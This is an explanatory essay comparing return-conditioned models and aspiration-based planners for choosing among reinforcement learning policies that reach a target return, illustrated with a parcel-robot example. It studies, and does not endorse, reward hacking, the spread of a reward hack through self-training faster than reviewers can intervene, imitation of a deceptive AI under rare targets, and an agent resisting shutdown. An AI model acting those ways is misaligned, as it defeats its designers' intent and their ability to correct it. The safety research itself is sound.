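# Choosing among policies that reach a target return: training data or explicit criteria

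## Why a target return leaves behaviour open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward at each step. Its designers usually want it to collect as much reward as possible, but some researchers instead give it a target total to reach. Many ways of behaving will usually reach the target, so something else must determine which one the agent adopts. In some systems the training data determine this, and the agent behaves as past agents did when they got that total. In others the designers specify further criteria, such as a steady result or a small impact on the surroundings, and the agent works out which actions meet them well.

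The main reason for giving up maximization is that people rarely manage to write a reward that captures everything they care about. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small simulated environments and optimized an imperfect stand-in for a "true" reward harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward ended below a peak it had reached earlier. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, also worry that a maximizing agent can score highly in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. A target return removes the incentive to take extreme actions but does not rule them out.

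### Episode, policy, return and world model

For a robot that delivers parcels, an *episode* is one delivery run, from setting out to stopping. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of it taking each action in each situation. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) use "policy" for both deterministic rules, which give one action per situation, and random ones.

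The *return* is the total reward the robot collects over one episode. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, which makes them count for less, but this isn't necessary for a task of known length, like the robot's. The policy and the world may both be random, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. Its *expected return* is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

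A *world model* is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome of each action is. Gammelli and colleagues treat it as optional. Some agents learn purely by trial and error, while an agent with a world model can consider the likely outcomes of an action before taking it.

Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in the second part of *Aspiration-Based Designs*, write "Total" where others write "return". The arithmetic is the same, but they use a different word because more of the quantity their agent adds up is not necessarily better. The quantity could be a client's body mass or the global mean temperature.

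### A parcel robot with a target of 10

Suppose the robot has a target return of 10 and its owners have a log of 1,000 earlier runs. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. The robot can take six routes, one of which does not appear in the log. The numbers are invented, and damage does not affect the return.

| Route | What the robot does | Return | Logged runs | Damage |
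|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the paved path | 10 | 300 | 0 |
| B | Cuts across a flower bed | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| C | Gambles | 20 or 0, with equal chance | 200 | 0 |
| D | Goes through the cellar | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| E | Gives up early | 5 | 300 | 0 |
| F | Carries a double load | 20 | 100 | 0 |

Routes A, B and D return 10 every time. Route C averages ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. Neither E nor F returns 10, but a robot that takes E two-thirds of the time and F one-third also averages ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 20 = 10. One of these five ways of working wrecks the cellar, but all five have the same average return.

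"Reach 10" can mean three things. If the robot must return exactly 10 on every run, only A, B and D qualify. If it must return at least 10, F also qualifies, and C meets the target on some runs. If it must return 10 on average, C qualifies, as do many mixtures of policies. A *successful policy* is any policy that meets the target in the sense the robot's owners have specified. The average suits recurring errands such as a household's weekly apple shopping, the running example of Heitzig and colleagues, where a surplus one week makes up for a shortage the next. "At least" is closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, since an agent with that goal may still maximize.

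The mixture of E and F is an instance of a general recipe. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, if the world model is correct, an agent can hit any target between the lowest and the highest achievable expected return. It tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and then either maximizes for the whole episode or minimizes for the whole episode. The probability of maximizing has to be

(target − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

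which for the robot is (10 − 5) / (20 − 5) = ⅓. They raise the recipe in order to reject it. An agent with the task of restoring the pre-industrial climate, and with global mean temperature as its measure, could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The expected temperature would be exactly right.

### Counting dimensions

An instruction to maximize expected return would leave the robot only one policy, always taking route F. Route F has the highest expected return, 20, and a robot that sometimes takes any other route averages less.

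Much the same holds in larger problems, for a geometric reason. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it produces each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If there are |S| situations and |A| actions, these frequencies lie in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The factor is |A| − 1 because the action probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the others determine the last. The achievable frequencies fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners, and every corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes.

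Expected return is linear on this solid, because it is the sum of each frequency times its reward. Policies with the same expected return therefore lie on a flat slice through the solid. If we slide the slice toward higher return until it is about to leave the solid, the last point of contact is the maximum, usually a single corner. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) likewise describes reward maximization as a linear program on the polytope. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for the solid that value functions span (a value function lists the expected return from each starting situation). The linear objectives with more than one maximum there have measure zero, so an objective drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce a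 tie.

People don't draw rewards at random, though, and the rewards they write are full of symmetries. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, count 252 shortest routes between opposite corners of a six-by-six grid where only the goal gives a reward, and all of them are optimal. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) treats it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies. Policies also tie trivially when they differ only in situations that never arise, because those differences don't affect the return. The claim that maximization leaves one policy, or a few, therefore describes the typical case and fails for some ordinary tasks.

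In his argument for targets, Jobst Heitzig takes the space of all policies to have a large number of dimensions, d. Requiring the expected total to equal a given value adds one equation, which removes one dimension, so the successful policies form a set of d − 1 dimensions. If the expected total only has to fall within an interval, the set keeps all d dimensions and has a positive volume. A maximization goal typically leaves a set of far lower dimension, often a single point.

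The robot is small enough to check this by hand. Its policy consists of six probabilities that add up to one, so d = 5. Write *e* and *f* for the probabilities of routes E and F. The expected return is then

10 − 5*e* + 10*f*,

and it equals 10 exactly when *e* = 2*f*. The owners can divide the remaining probability among A, B, C and D as they please, which leaves four free numbers out of five. With a target of anything between 9 and 11, all five can vary within limits. The stricter senses of "reach" leave less. A robot that must return exactly 10 on every run can mix only A, B and D, a set of two dimensions. For at least 10 on every run it can add F, which makes three.

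The number of dimensions is a poor measure of how much freedom a target leaves, though. An average target of 19 also leaves the robot four dimensions, yet every policy that meets it has the robot carry a double load on at least nine runs in ten. At 20 the only policy left is "always F", and above 20 there is none. A target leaves much freedom only when it is well inside the achievable range. Another reason Heitzig prefers intervals to exact values is that a policy has to be very precise to hit an exact average. He suspects that policies special in this way may be dangerous, but this is an intuition that the geometry does not establish.

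### Equal returns, different behaviour

Policies with equal return can differ in rare or safety-critical situations, and Shihab and colleagues show that it can take a great many questions to find out which one an agent follows. In their hard case, chance sends the agent down one of many branches, and every action earns the same reward. Each candidate policy does something unusual on only one branch. An auditor can ask what the agent would do in any one situation, but in nearly every situation, nearly all the candidates act the same way. With 1,024 branches, the auditor needs 921 questions for a 90 per cent chance of identifying the right policy.

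How hard successful policies are to audit depends on where they differ. The 252 routes across the grid are easy to tell apart, because an auditor who follows the agent's answers from start to goal has the whole route after ten questions. A large set of policies is hard to audit when each is unusual in only a few places that the auditor has no reason to check. It is therefore valuable to choose well among successful policies, rather than accept any of them and inspect it afterwards.

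### Two rules for choosing

*Data-based selection* chooses among successful policies by how often their behaviour occurs in the training data. A *return-conditioned model* selects policies this way. It learns to predict the actions in recorded episodes given their return, then takes the target return as its input when it runs. *Criterion-based selection* chooses by a stated secondary measure, such as variance or impact. This is how an *aspiration-based planner* works. It uses a world model to keep the expected total within a set range without maximizing it.

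The table shows where the rules differ. The log contains no cellar runs, so data-based selection gives the robot no reason to go through the cellar. But the log contains 100 runs across the flower bed, which count in favour of B no matter how much the gardener minds. Criterion-based selection can exclude both B and D if the designers thought to include damage as a criterion and the world model predicts it. If they thought to include only low variance, the planner would avoid the gamble but have no reason to prefer the paved path to the cellar.

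Both approaches need a way to say how far a policy departs from recorded behaviour. The standard measure is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy that takes each route *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and a log in which that route has the share *q*(*x*), it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ),

in units called nats. It is zero when the policy reproduces the log exactly. A robot that always takes the paved path, which makes up 30 per cent of the log, scores ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. One that always crosses the flower bed scores ln(1/0.1), about 2.3. Any chance at all of going through the cellar makes the divergence infinite, since the log gives that route a share of zero. The order of the two distributions matters. Measured the other way round, from the log to "always A", the divergence is infinite as well, because the log contains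 routes that this policy never takes.

One criterion that Dima and colleagues propose for a planner is the KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Milosevic and Scherf describe its more common use, in training methods that penalize each new version of a policy for moving far from the previous one. A designer can therefore make "stay close to the data" an explicit criterion, so the two rules overlap more than their definitions suggest.

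It is still unclear which rule gives stronger safety guarantees, and with what drawbacks. Selecting a policy based on training data requires a log that represents the behaviour people want, while selecting by explicit criteria requires an accurate world model and criteria under which harmful ways of reaching the target return score badly.

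## The case for letting the training data decide

A return-conditioned model needs only a log of past episodes and their rewards, not a world model or a list of harms. The log also reflects whatever care the recorded agents took, even if nobody wrote it into the reward.

### Training and running the model

To prepare the log for training, the designers compute the *return-to-go* for each step of each episode, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If one run along the paved path had three steps, with rewards of 4, 0 and 6, its returns-to-go would be 10, 6 and 6. A neural network then receives the situation and the return-to-go at each step, and learns to predict the action that the recorded agent took, using ordinary supervised learning.

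To run the model, the owners enter a target return of 10. The model gives a probability for each action, the robot takes one of them, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. After a first delivery worth 4, the target is 6. If that delivery is worth 7 instead, the target drops to 3, and the robot continues as the recorded agents did when they had 3 left to collect.

The idea goes back to Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Conventional methods take an action and predict the reward. Schmidhuber's network instead takes a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time", and produces the action. The training examples come from hindsight, because any stretch of past behaviour exactly obeys the command to get the reward it got in the time it took. A trial of 1,000 steps contains roughly half a million such stretches.

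Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. They first define the probability of an action as the fraction of matching stretches in the log that began with it. A stretch matches if it starts in the given situation, lasts the given time and collects the given return. Counting fails when the log has no matching stretch, so they train a network to fill the gaps. Schmidhuber gives the example of a video game in which two equally long paths lead round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The network may learn to go left half the time because half the matching episodes did. Srivastava and colleagues also keep only the best episodes for training, and warn that the finished agent may not reliably obey commands for low returns, so modest episodes are worth keeping when the target is modest.

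Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) made the approach popular with *Decision Transformer*, which feeds sequences of returns-to-go, situations and actions to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Trained on 1 per cent of another agent's recorded play of the video game Breakout, it scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. The same network without the return as input scored 138.9. On another game, Qbert, Decision Transformer scored only 15.1, against 104.2 for a conventional method. When the researchers varied the target return, the model's returns correlated strongly with it on every task and matched it almost perfectly on some.

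The method doesn't require a transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later version that uses a small, plain network, and warns that a target far above anything in the data makes the model extrapolate in ways its training does nothing to control. Gammelli and colleagues also teach a cruder method, which keeps the top *k* per cent of episodes and imitates those. Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own model. On simulated robots with plenty of data, imitating the best 10 per cent of episodes did about as well, averaging 56.7 to the model's 56.1. On Breakout, with little data, imitation scored 28.5 and the model 267.5, because imitation discarded episodes that still held information about how the game works. To a first approximation, then, a return-conditioned model imitates the episodes that match the target and uses the others to improve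 that imitation.

### The selection rule

Write π₀(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. A model that has learned the log perfectly outputs the probability that the recorded agent took *a*, given that it was in *s* and went on to reach the target. By Bayes' rule, this is

π(*a* | *s*, target) = π₀(*a* | *s*) × P(target | *s*, *a*) / P(target | *s*).

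The denominator is the same for every action, so

π(*a* | *s*, target) ∝ π₀(*a* | *s*) × P(target | *s*, *a*).

The first factor is how common the action was in the log, and the second is how often the recorded agents reached the target after taking it. If either factor is zero, the action gets a probability of zero, so the policy never chooses an action that is missing from the log, even one that would always reach the target.

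For the parcel robot the only action is the choice of route. Assume that half the logged gambles paid off.

| Route | Share of the log | Given exactly 10 | Given at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, paved path | 30% | 75% | 50% |
| B, flower bed | 10% | 25% | 17% |
| C, gamble | 20% | 0 | 17% |
| D, cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, gives up early | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| F, double load | 10% | 0 | 17% |

Of the 1,000 runs, 400 returned exactly 10, so the target frequency *q* is 0.4. Route A accounts for 300 of those 400 runs, or 75 per cent, and Route B for the other 100, or 25 per cent. The cellar's first factor is zero.

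There is no column for the third sense of "reach 10", which is to reach it on average. The model's input is the return of an actual episode, and no single gamble returns 10, so an owner who cares only about the average can't express that with this kind of input.

The result has a simple description in terms of KL divergence. Any policy *p* that always returns 10 by recorded routes satisfies

KL(*p* ‖ log) = ln(1/*q*) + KL(*p* ‖ conditioned policy).

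The last term is zero only if *p* is the conditioned policy itself. Data-based selection therefore yields the policy closest to recorded behaviour among all those that always return 10. Its divergence from that behaviour is ln(1/0.4), about 0.9 nats, compared with 1.2 for "always A", which the gardener would prefer.

### Values that the reward leaves out

Sam Marks sets out the safety case in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022). If a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, it produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, draws a normal-looking cat when given the right caption. Marks worries that an agent which optimizes the world for a score will produce the equivalent of the jumble. He would like a normal-looking world that also scores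 well, and a return-conditioned model uses the target return the way an image model uses a caption.

Marks mainly argues that a model trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause harms that they avoided, whatever target return it is given. If the people in the log never knocked over a vase because they knew that nobody likes broken vases, the model is unlikely to break one, even if the reward doesn't mention vases. For the same reason, it is unlikely to engage in *reward hacking*, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Marks expects such a model to produce fewer novel behaviours of any sort, and so less deception and less resistance to being switched off. It also breaks nothing while it learns, because it learns from a fixed log. He presents these arguments as suggestive, and notes that other kinds of imitation share some of the advantages.

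I find it useful to separate two claims here.

The first claim is that harm which never occurs in the log stays rare. The selection rule supports this, since it gives the cellar a probability of zero. The second is that the log reflects what people value. Whether that is true depends on who made the log, as the flower bed example shows. A commenter on Marks's post also points out a gap in the first claim, which is that a model that strays close to a vase, where people never went, has no examples to follow and may behave erratically. How well a real network copes with such errors depends on the data and the learning, which a later section discusses.

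The rule that excludes the cellar also excludes harmless new shortcuts, and Marks accepts that the model can't do much better than the best people in its data. The rule also requires people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if not well. Marks thinks this is plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company, but doubtful for managing a smart power grid.

### Fixed returns, percentiles and exponential preference

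Marks distinguishes three meanings of "condition on high reward." The designers can fix a return they would be happy with, ask for a return in some top percentile of those in the log, or let the model draw a target at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the return.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) takes the exponential route. At every step the model draws a target return *R* with a probability proportional to

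P(*R*) × exp( κ (*R* − lowest) / (highest − lowest) ),

where P(*R*) is the model's own estimate of how likely that return is, and κ sets the strength of the preference. It then predicts an action for that target.

The choice matters a lot if the robot's log also includes one run in which a faulty counter credited the robot with a return of 30.

| Condition | How often the robot imitates the faulty run |
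|---|---|
| A return of exactly 10 | never |
| A return in the top 20 per cent | 0.5% of runs |
| A return drawn in proportion to P(*R*) × exp(*R*) | 99% of runs |

The faulty run is only one of about 200 in the top 20 per cent, but in the last row its weight is e³⁰, which is 22,000 times the weight of a run that returned 20. The units of the return change the exact figure but not the pattern. This happens because, as Marks shows, drawing episodes in proportion to π₀ × exp(*R*) gives the same policy as maximizing the expected return minus the KL divergence from π₀. The KL term is a penalty for leaving the data, and a large enough reward outweighs it. He is therefore more nervous about this version and favours the percentile. For an agent that has to reach a return rather than beat one, the fixed target is the natural choice and the least exposed to freak results.

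### What imitating success optimizes

Marks argues informally. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves exactly which optimization problem the selection rule solves. Russo sorts episodes into successes and failures, and "returned exactly 10" can serve as success. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of success after action *a*, and *V*(*s*) its average over the actions of the behaviour policy. The selection rule then reads

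π₊(*a* | *s*) = π₀(*a* | *s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*).

Russo measures the departure from the data by the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(*a*) − π₀(*a*))² / π₀(*a*).

Because of the division by π₀(*a*), adding probability to a rare action increases the measured departure a lot, while dropping an action increases it only a little. The theorem is that π₊ gives the largest improvement in success among all policies whose average departure stays within a certain limit. The average is over the situations that successful episodes pass through. The improvement is a first-order estimate, which ignores that a new policy may lead the agent into different situations.

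In most methods of this family the designer picks the budget. Here the data set it, through a quantity Russo calls *action-influence*, the variance of *Q* across the behaviour policy's actions divided by *V*². It is large when the choice of action makes a big difference to success. In every situation, three quantities are equal:

relative gain in success = χ² departure from the data = action-influence.

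The relative gain measures the improvement from taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy. The robot makes only one choice, so its figures are easy to check. Success rises from 0.4 to 1, a relative gain of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The departure is 0.75²/0.3 + 0.25²/0.1 − 1 = 1.5. The variance of *Q* is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and dividing it by 0.4² also gives 1.5.

The identity also explains why the method sometimes barely improves the success rate. Russo's example is a bandit, a problem with a single choice between slot-machine arms. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Among the successes, 49.5 per cent came from the first arm and 50.5 per cent from the second, so the conditioned policy pulls them in those proportions. Action-influence is 0.0001, and the success rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005,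 which is 1 per cent of the way to the better arm's 0.505. When exact conditioning fails, it is because it hardly changes the policy; it never lowers the probability of success from any situation.

Russo also compares how much the probability of a rare action can increase. If the behaviour policy chooses an action with a small probability δ, that probability can rise to the order of √δ under a fixed chi-squared budget and to the order of 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL budget. For a one-in-a-million action and a budget of 1 on each measure, the maximum probabilities are about one in a thousand and about one in ten, respectively.

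This contrast is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes a fixed budget and success conditioning doesn't have one. Suppose the one-in-a-million action is the only one that succeeds. Then *V* equals δ, action-influence is (1 − δ)/δ, or nearly a million, and the conditioned policy takes the action every time. The budget keeps the method conservative when many recorded actions reach the target, but it becomes too large to constrain the policy when almost none do.

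The theorem protects measured success, and harm that nobody measured can still rise. For a single choice, the selection rule changes the average harm by

Cov(harm, *Q*) / *V*,

where the covariance is over the behaviour policy's actions. Harm rises if the harmful actions succeed more often than average, and falls if they succeed less often. In the log, the robot's average damage per run is 0.1. Conditioning on a return of 10 raises it to 0.25, in the same step that takes success from 40 to 100 per cent. Russo treats a closely related case, in which the designers' measure of success is a stand-in for the true objective. The gain on the true objective then depends on the correlation between the two across actions, and if the correlation is negative, the gain is a loss.

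Russo's result supports part of Marks's case. Conditioning cannot introduce harm that is absent from the log, and it can increase harm that occurs there by a factor of at most 1/*q*, which is 2.5 here. A later section derives a bound from this factor. Whether conditioning makes the robot gentler or rougher depends on the log. If clumsy runs tend both to break things and to miss the target, breakage falls even though no one measured it, but if the runs that reach the target do so by cutting corners, the model learns to do the same.

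### Rare targets and the actors who reach them

Adam Jermyn bases his objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) on this dependence. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction of what a trusted source would produce, and a generative model trained on human behaviour is a natural source. Jermyn imagines a language model that describes how a good person would do a task. One sample is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. To get more capability, the designers can take many samples and keep the best, or ask for an unusually able person, but both methods move away from the behaviour they had reason to trust.

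The danger comes partly from the actions being imitated and partly from who would take them. A model that has to match the work of an extremely capable biologist may imitate one whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. If the designers ask for still rarer performance, the best match may be a biologist more capable than any alive today, or a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. He adds that the extra power requires a lot of computation. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples takes 1,000 times as much computation as drawing one, and provides only about ten bits of selection.

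By Bayes' rule, selecting the runs that reach a target changes the mix of operators as well as the mix of actions. Suppose one run in 1,000 in a log comes from an operator who forges delivery receipts and always reaches the target. If honest operators reach it half the time, the forger accounts for 0.2 per cent of the successful runs. With a harder target that honest operators reach only once in 1,000 runs, the forger accounts for half of the successful runs in the same log.

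One reply in the comments accepts the trade-off but argues that it doesn't matter, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents built without a generative model, and needn't be safer than the generative model itself. The comparison holds where the training data are in fact safe and the task needs little filtering, and the commenter sees a greater danger in data that were unsafe to begin with. The numbers in the forger example support this. Jermyn's objection is strong when designers want record performance but weakens when the target is one that ordinary people often reach, although such a target also gives designers little that they couldn't have had from ordinary people.

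### Feeding the model's own episodes back

Marks answers Jermyn by proposing that designers keep asking for ordinary performance while the standard of "ordinary" rises. They would ask for pretty good biology rather than the best biologist's best work, then add the results to the training data and ask again. Marks doesn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn replies that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating humans to imitating a deceptive AI, and that it seems better than asking for superhuman work directly. But this doesn't reassure him much, because a continuous path could also lead from the median human to a very dangerous model.

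The technique comes from *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022). After training on the log, the model acts in its environment. The program labels each new episode with the return it achieved, regardless of the target, and stores it in place of the oldest episode in memory. Zheng and colleagues found that an unmodified Decision Transformer collapses when used this way, so they force the policy to keep a minimum amount of randomness so that it continues to try different actions.

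Marks expects bad behaviour to spread slowly in such a system. Suppose that the memory holds 10,000 episodes, that the model aims for the top 5 per cent, and that one episode contains a reward hack with an enormous return. The top 5 per cent contains 500 episodes, and the other 499 are ordinary. A critic in the comments on his post argues that behaviour could change suddenly, because a capable model needs only one example to learn that far higher rewards exist, and may then plan to get them. Marks answers that the model has learned to act like past episodes with the requested return, and doesn't plan to obtain it.

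Marks's arithmetic is right for one round, but the effect compounds over later rounds. If the model is exact and each round replaces the whole memory, the hack appears in 0.2 per cent of the first round's episodes, or 20 of them. All 20 are among the top 500 episodes, so hacks make up 4 per cent of the second round, or 400 episodes, and 80 per cent of the third. Reviewers who inspect 100 episodes a round have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a hack in the first round and a 98 per cent chance in the second. They therefore get the opportunity to intervene that Marks hopes for, but it lasts only about one round. He also suggests keeping half of the training data human. If the percentile is taken over the whole memory, this changes the shares in the first three rounds to 0.2, 2 and 20 per cent, but the fourth round is all hacks with or without the human data.

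A fixed target works better. Once the robot always returns exactly 10, conditioning on 10 again leaves the probabilities of the paved path and the flower bed at 75 and 25 per cent, apart from sampling error. But if the robot learns only from its own latest runs, these errors add up until only one route is left, with a 25 per cent chance that it is the flower bed.

Designers who let the standard rise without limit end up with a maximizer. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study the update in which each round multiplies an action's probability by its expected return and divides by the average. Under broad conditions, the policy's value converges to the best that any policy can achieve with the actions the first policy used. For the robot, the share of double loads rises from 10 per cent to 21 after one round, 84 after five and 99 after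 ten. Russo finds that if the designers collect fresh episodes after every small adjustment of the network, imitating successes is the same as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, up to the size of the steps. Any caution the method has comes from training on old data for a while before collecting more.

Random environments add a further difficulty. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated training on the agent's own episodes leads to optimal behaviour if the outcome of every action is certain, and to nearly optimal behaviour if the randomness is slight. With more randomness, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly change how well the agent reaches its goals. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) gives up pure imitation when training on the agent's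 own episodes and adjusts the model by reinforcement learning instead. Marks expected this step to improve performance and probably ruin the safety advantages.

In Brun and Sun's analysis, an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the robot would never go through the cellar. The Online Decision Transformer removes that protection because it forces some randomness. A robot that has to keep trying different actions may eventually try the cellar. That run would return exactly 10, and the program would store it as another example of how to reach the target.

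## The case for choosing by explicit criteria

A program that records only returns cannot distinguish a run through the cellar from one along the paved path, whereas an aspiration-based planner can if its owners specify that they want to avoid damage and its world model predicts that damage.

### A decision rule written by hand

SatisfIA is a research project on planners of this kind. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads it, and about 15 volunteers work on it part-time. They specify goals as ranges, which they call *aspirations*. For example, a system that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

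Heitzig wants programmers to write the decision rule by hand, with no part of it learned in training. People can then read the rule before the agent runs and prove things about it. A return-conditioned model has no such rule to read. Bayes' rule describes what the model would do if it had learned its training data perfectly, but only tests can show how close a given network comes to this.

The world model may still be learned, so Heitzig keeps it separate from the decision rule. The world model predicts what each action would lead to, and the rule uses those predictions to pick an action. This excludes a single large network that does both jobs, and Heitzig grants that systems built on language models don't have this modular form. The separation lets owners who start to care about flower beds add a penalty for trampling them without retraining anything, provided the world model already predicts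 trampled flowers. However, the proofs cover only the rule, and a realistic world model would be a large learned network that nobody can check by reading it.

Heitzig also proposes, as a working hypothesis, that some useful safety criteria have little to do with particular human values. Examples are how much the agent randomizes, how much it changes its surroundings, how novel its behaviour is, and how much power it has to alter the world drastically. He compares them loosely to caution, modesty and patience. If he is right, designers need only a few structural measures instead of a full list of what people care about.

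One commenter objects that the real danger is conflict between goals and has little to do with maximization. An agent that wants a few trillion paperclips and no more may still fight the people who would switch it off. Heitzig agrees that aspirations don't solve this. He would have the system reject such a task and, for the most powerful systems, have a human jury approve the plans. He claims only that aspirations may be one necessary ingredient of safety.

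### How rare unsafe solutions are

A simpler way to choose among the policies that reach a target would be to draw one at random. The idea is that extreme policies are unusual, so a random draw would probably miss them. Heitzig's central argument for explicit criteria is that the unsafe ways to reach a goal may not be rare enough for a uniform draw to avoid them. He also objects to the amount of computation, since a task with two actions in each of 100 situations already has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) policies that never randomize.

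Longer tasks make this worse. Suppose that at every step, one in 100 of the actions compatible with the target does some harm. An agent that picks uniformly among the compatible actions then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 100 steps without doing harm.

Heitzig also uses the point to defend his own design. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that every scheme based on expected utility gives agents incentives to seek power. Heitzig reads this as a counting argument, which seems to assume that the agent draws its policy uniformly from some set. If the agent instead selects policies by how safe they are, the count alone does not determine what it will do.

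For the same reason, the scarcity argument doesn't carry over directly to data-based selection, which isn't uniform either. A robot that picks uniformly among the three routes that always return 10 wrecks the cellar on one run in three. That figure depends on how the designers list the routes, and it rises to one in two if they list the cellar's left and right staircases separately. A robot that copies the log never enters the cellar, however many staircases the cellar has. Under data-based selection, the chance of harm depends on the share of successful recorded runs that use harmful solutions, not on how many such solutions exist.

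The share of recorded successes that involve harm can be large, as it was for the flower bed and for the operator who forged receipts. Heitzig's worry therefore still applies, but to recorded successes rather than to all possible policies. This version is easier to investigate because people can inspect a log, whereas nobody can survey every possible policy. But inspectors find only the harms they know to look for, just as designers write criteria only for the harms they think of.

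The two approaches are also closer than the argument suggests. A reader of the second part of *Aspiration-Based Designs* described the method as combining policies from some "mostly safe" distribution, and the reply was "Exactly!" A log of careful behaviour is an obvious source of such a distribution.

### Keeping the average on target

The planner needs a way to hit its target that leaves the choice of actions as open as possible. Heitzig and colleagues provide one for tasks with a single measure. Before the episode, the planner works backwards from the end to compute the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach for every situation and action. These two numbers bound the *feasible range*. In each situation, the planner has an aspiration *e*, the total it should still collect on average, and proceeds as follows.

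1. It gives every action an aspiration. This is *e* itself if *e* lies in the action's feasible range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. It picks one action whose aspiration *e*₋ is at or below *e*, and one whose aspiration *e*₊ is at or above *e*.
3. It takes the upper action with probability *p* = (*e* − *e*₋) / (*e*₊ − *e*₋), and otherwise the lower one. If both aspirations equal *e*, any probability will do.
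4. It observes which situation follows. If the chosen action's aspiration was a fraction λ of the way up the action's range, the new aspiration is the same fraction of the way up the new situation's range.

Any pair of actions that satisfies the condition in step 2 will do, and this is where the criteria come in.

Step 4 rescales aspirations rather than subtracting each reward from the target, as a return-conditioned model does, because subtraction can miss the target on average. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas 2023), a report on an internship with Heitzig, gives an example. The target is 10, and chance decides whether the agent first receives 15 or 1. After 15 it would need −5, which it can't get, so it ends with 15. After 1 it needs 9 and gets it, so it ends with 10. The average is 12.5. Rescaling prevents this by setting the aspirations for both cases together, so the agent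 aims lower after receiving 1 to make up for the overshoot after 15.

### A shopping trip in two steps

Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a trip to buy apples. The agent starts at home and wants 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three. If it walks, it is certain to get there. If it takes the bus, it arrives before closing time with probability ⅔ and otherwise returns with nothing.

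| Action | Feasible range | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |

Suppose the planner picks "stay" as its lower action and "walk" as its upper one. The probability of walking is (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = ⅚. The aspiration for walking is at the bottom of its range, so λ is 0 and the agent buys one pack. On average it brings home ⅚ × 3 = 2.5 apples.

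If the planner pairs "stay" with "bus" instead, the bus has exactly the right aspiration, so the agent takes it for certain. Now λ is (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = ¼. The range at the market is 3 to 6, so an agent that arrives in time has a new aspiration of 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3.75. It buys two packs with probability ¼ and one pack otherwise. The average is ⅔ × 3.75, which is again 2.5.

The target gives no reason to prefer either plan, but the household would notice the difference. The agent that may take the bus comes home empty-handed one time in three, and the agent that may walk, one time in six. The variance of the total is 4.25 with the bus and 1.25 on foot.

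The walking plan shows a weakness of the algorithm. Whenever an aspiration falls outside an action's range, step 1 moves it to one end of that range, and if the agent takes that action, it minimizes or maximizes the return for the rest of the episode. In the walking plan, this only means buying one pack, but in other tasks it could cause the extreme behaviour that the target was meant to prevent. Heitzig and colleagues suggest computing the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the minimizing and maximizing ones.

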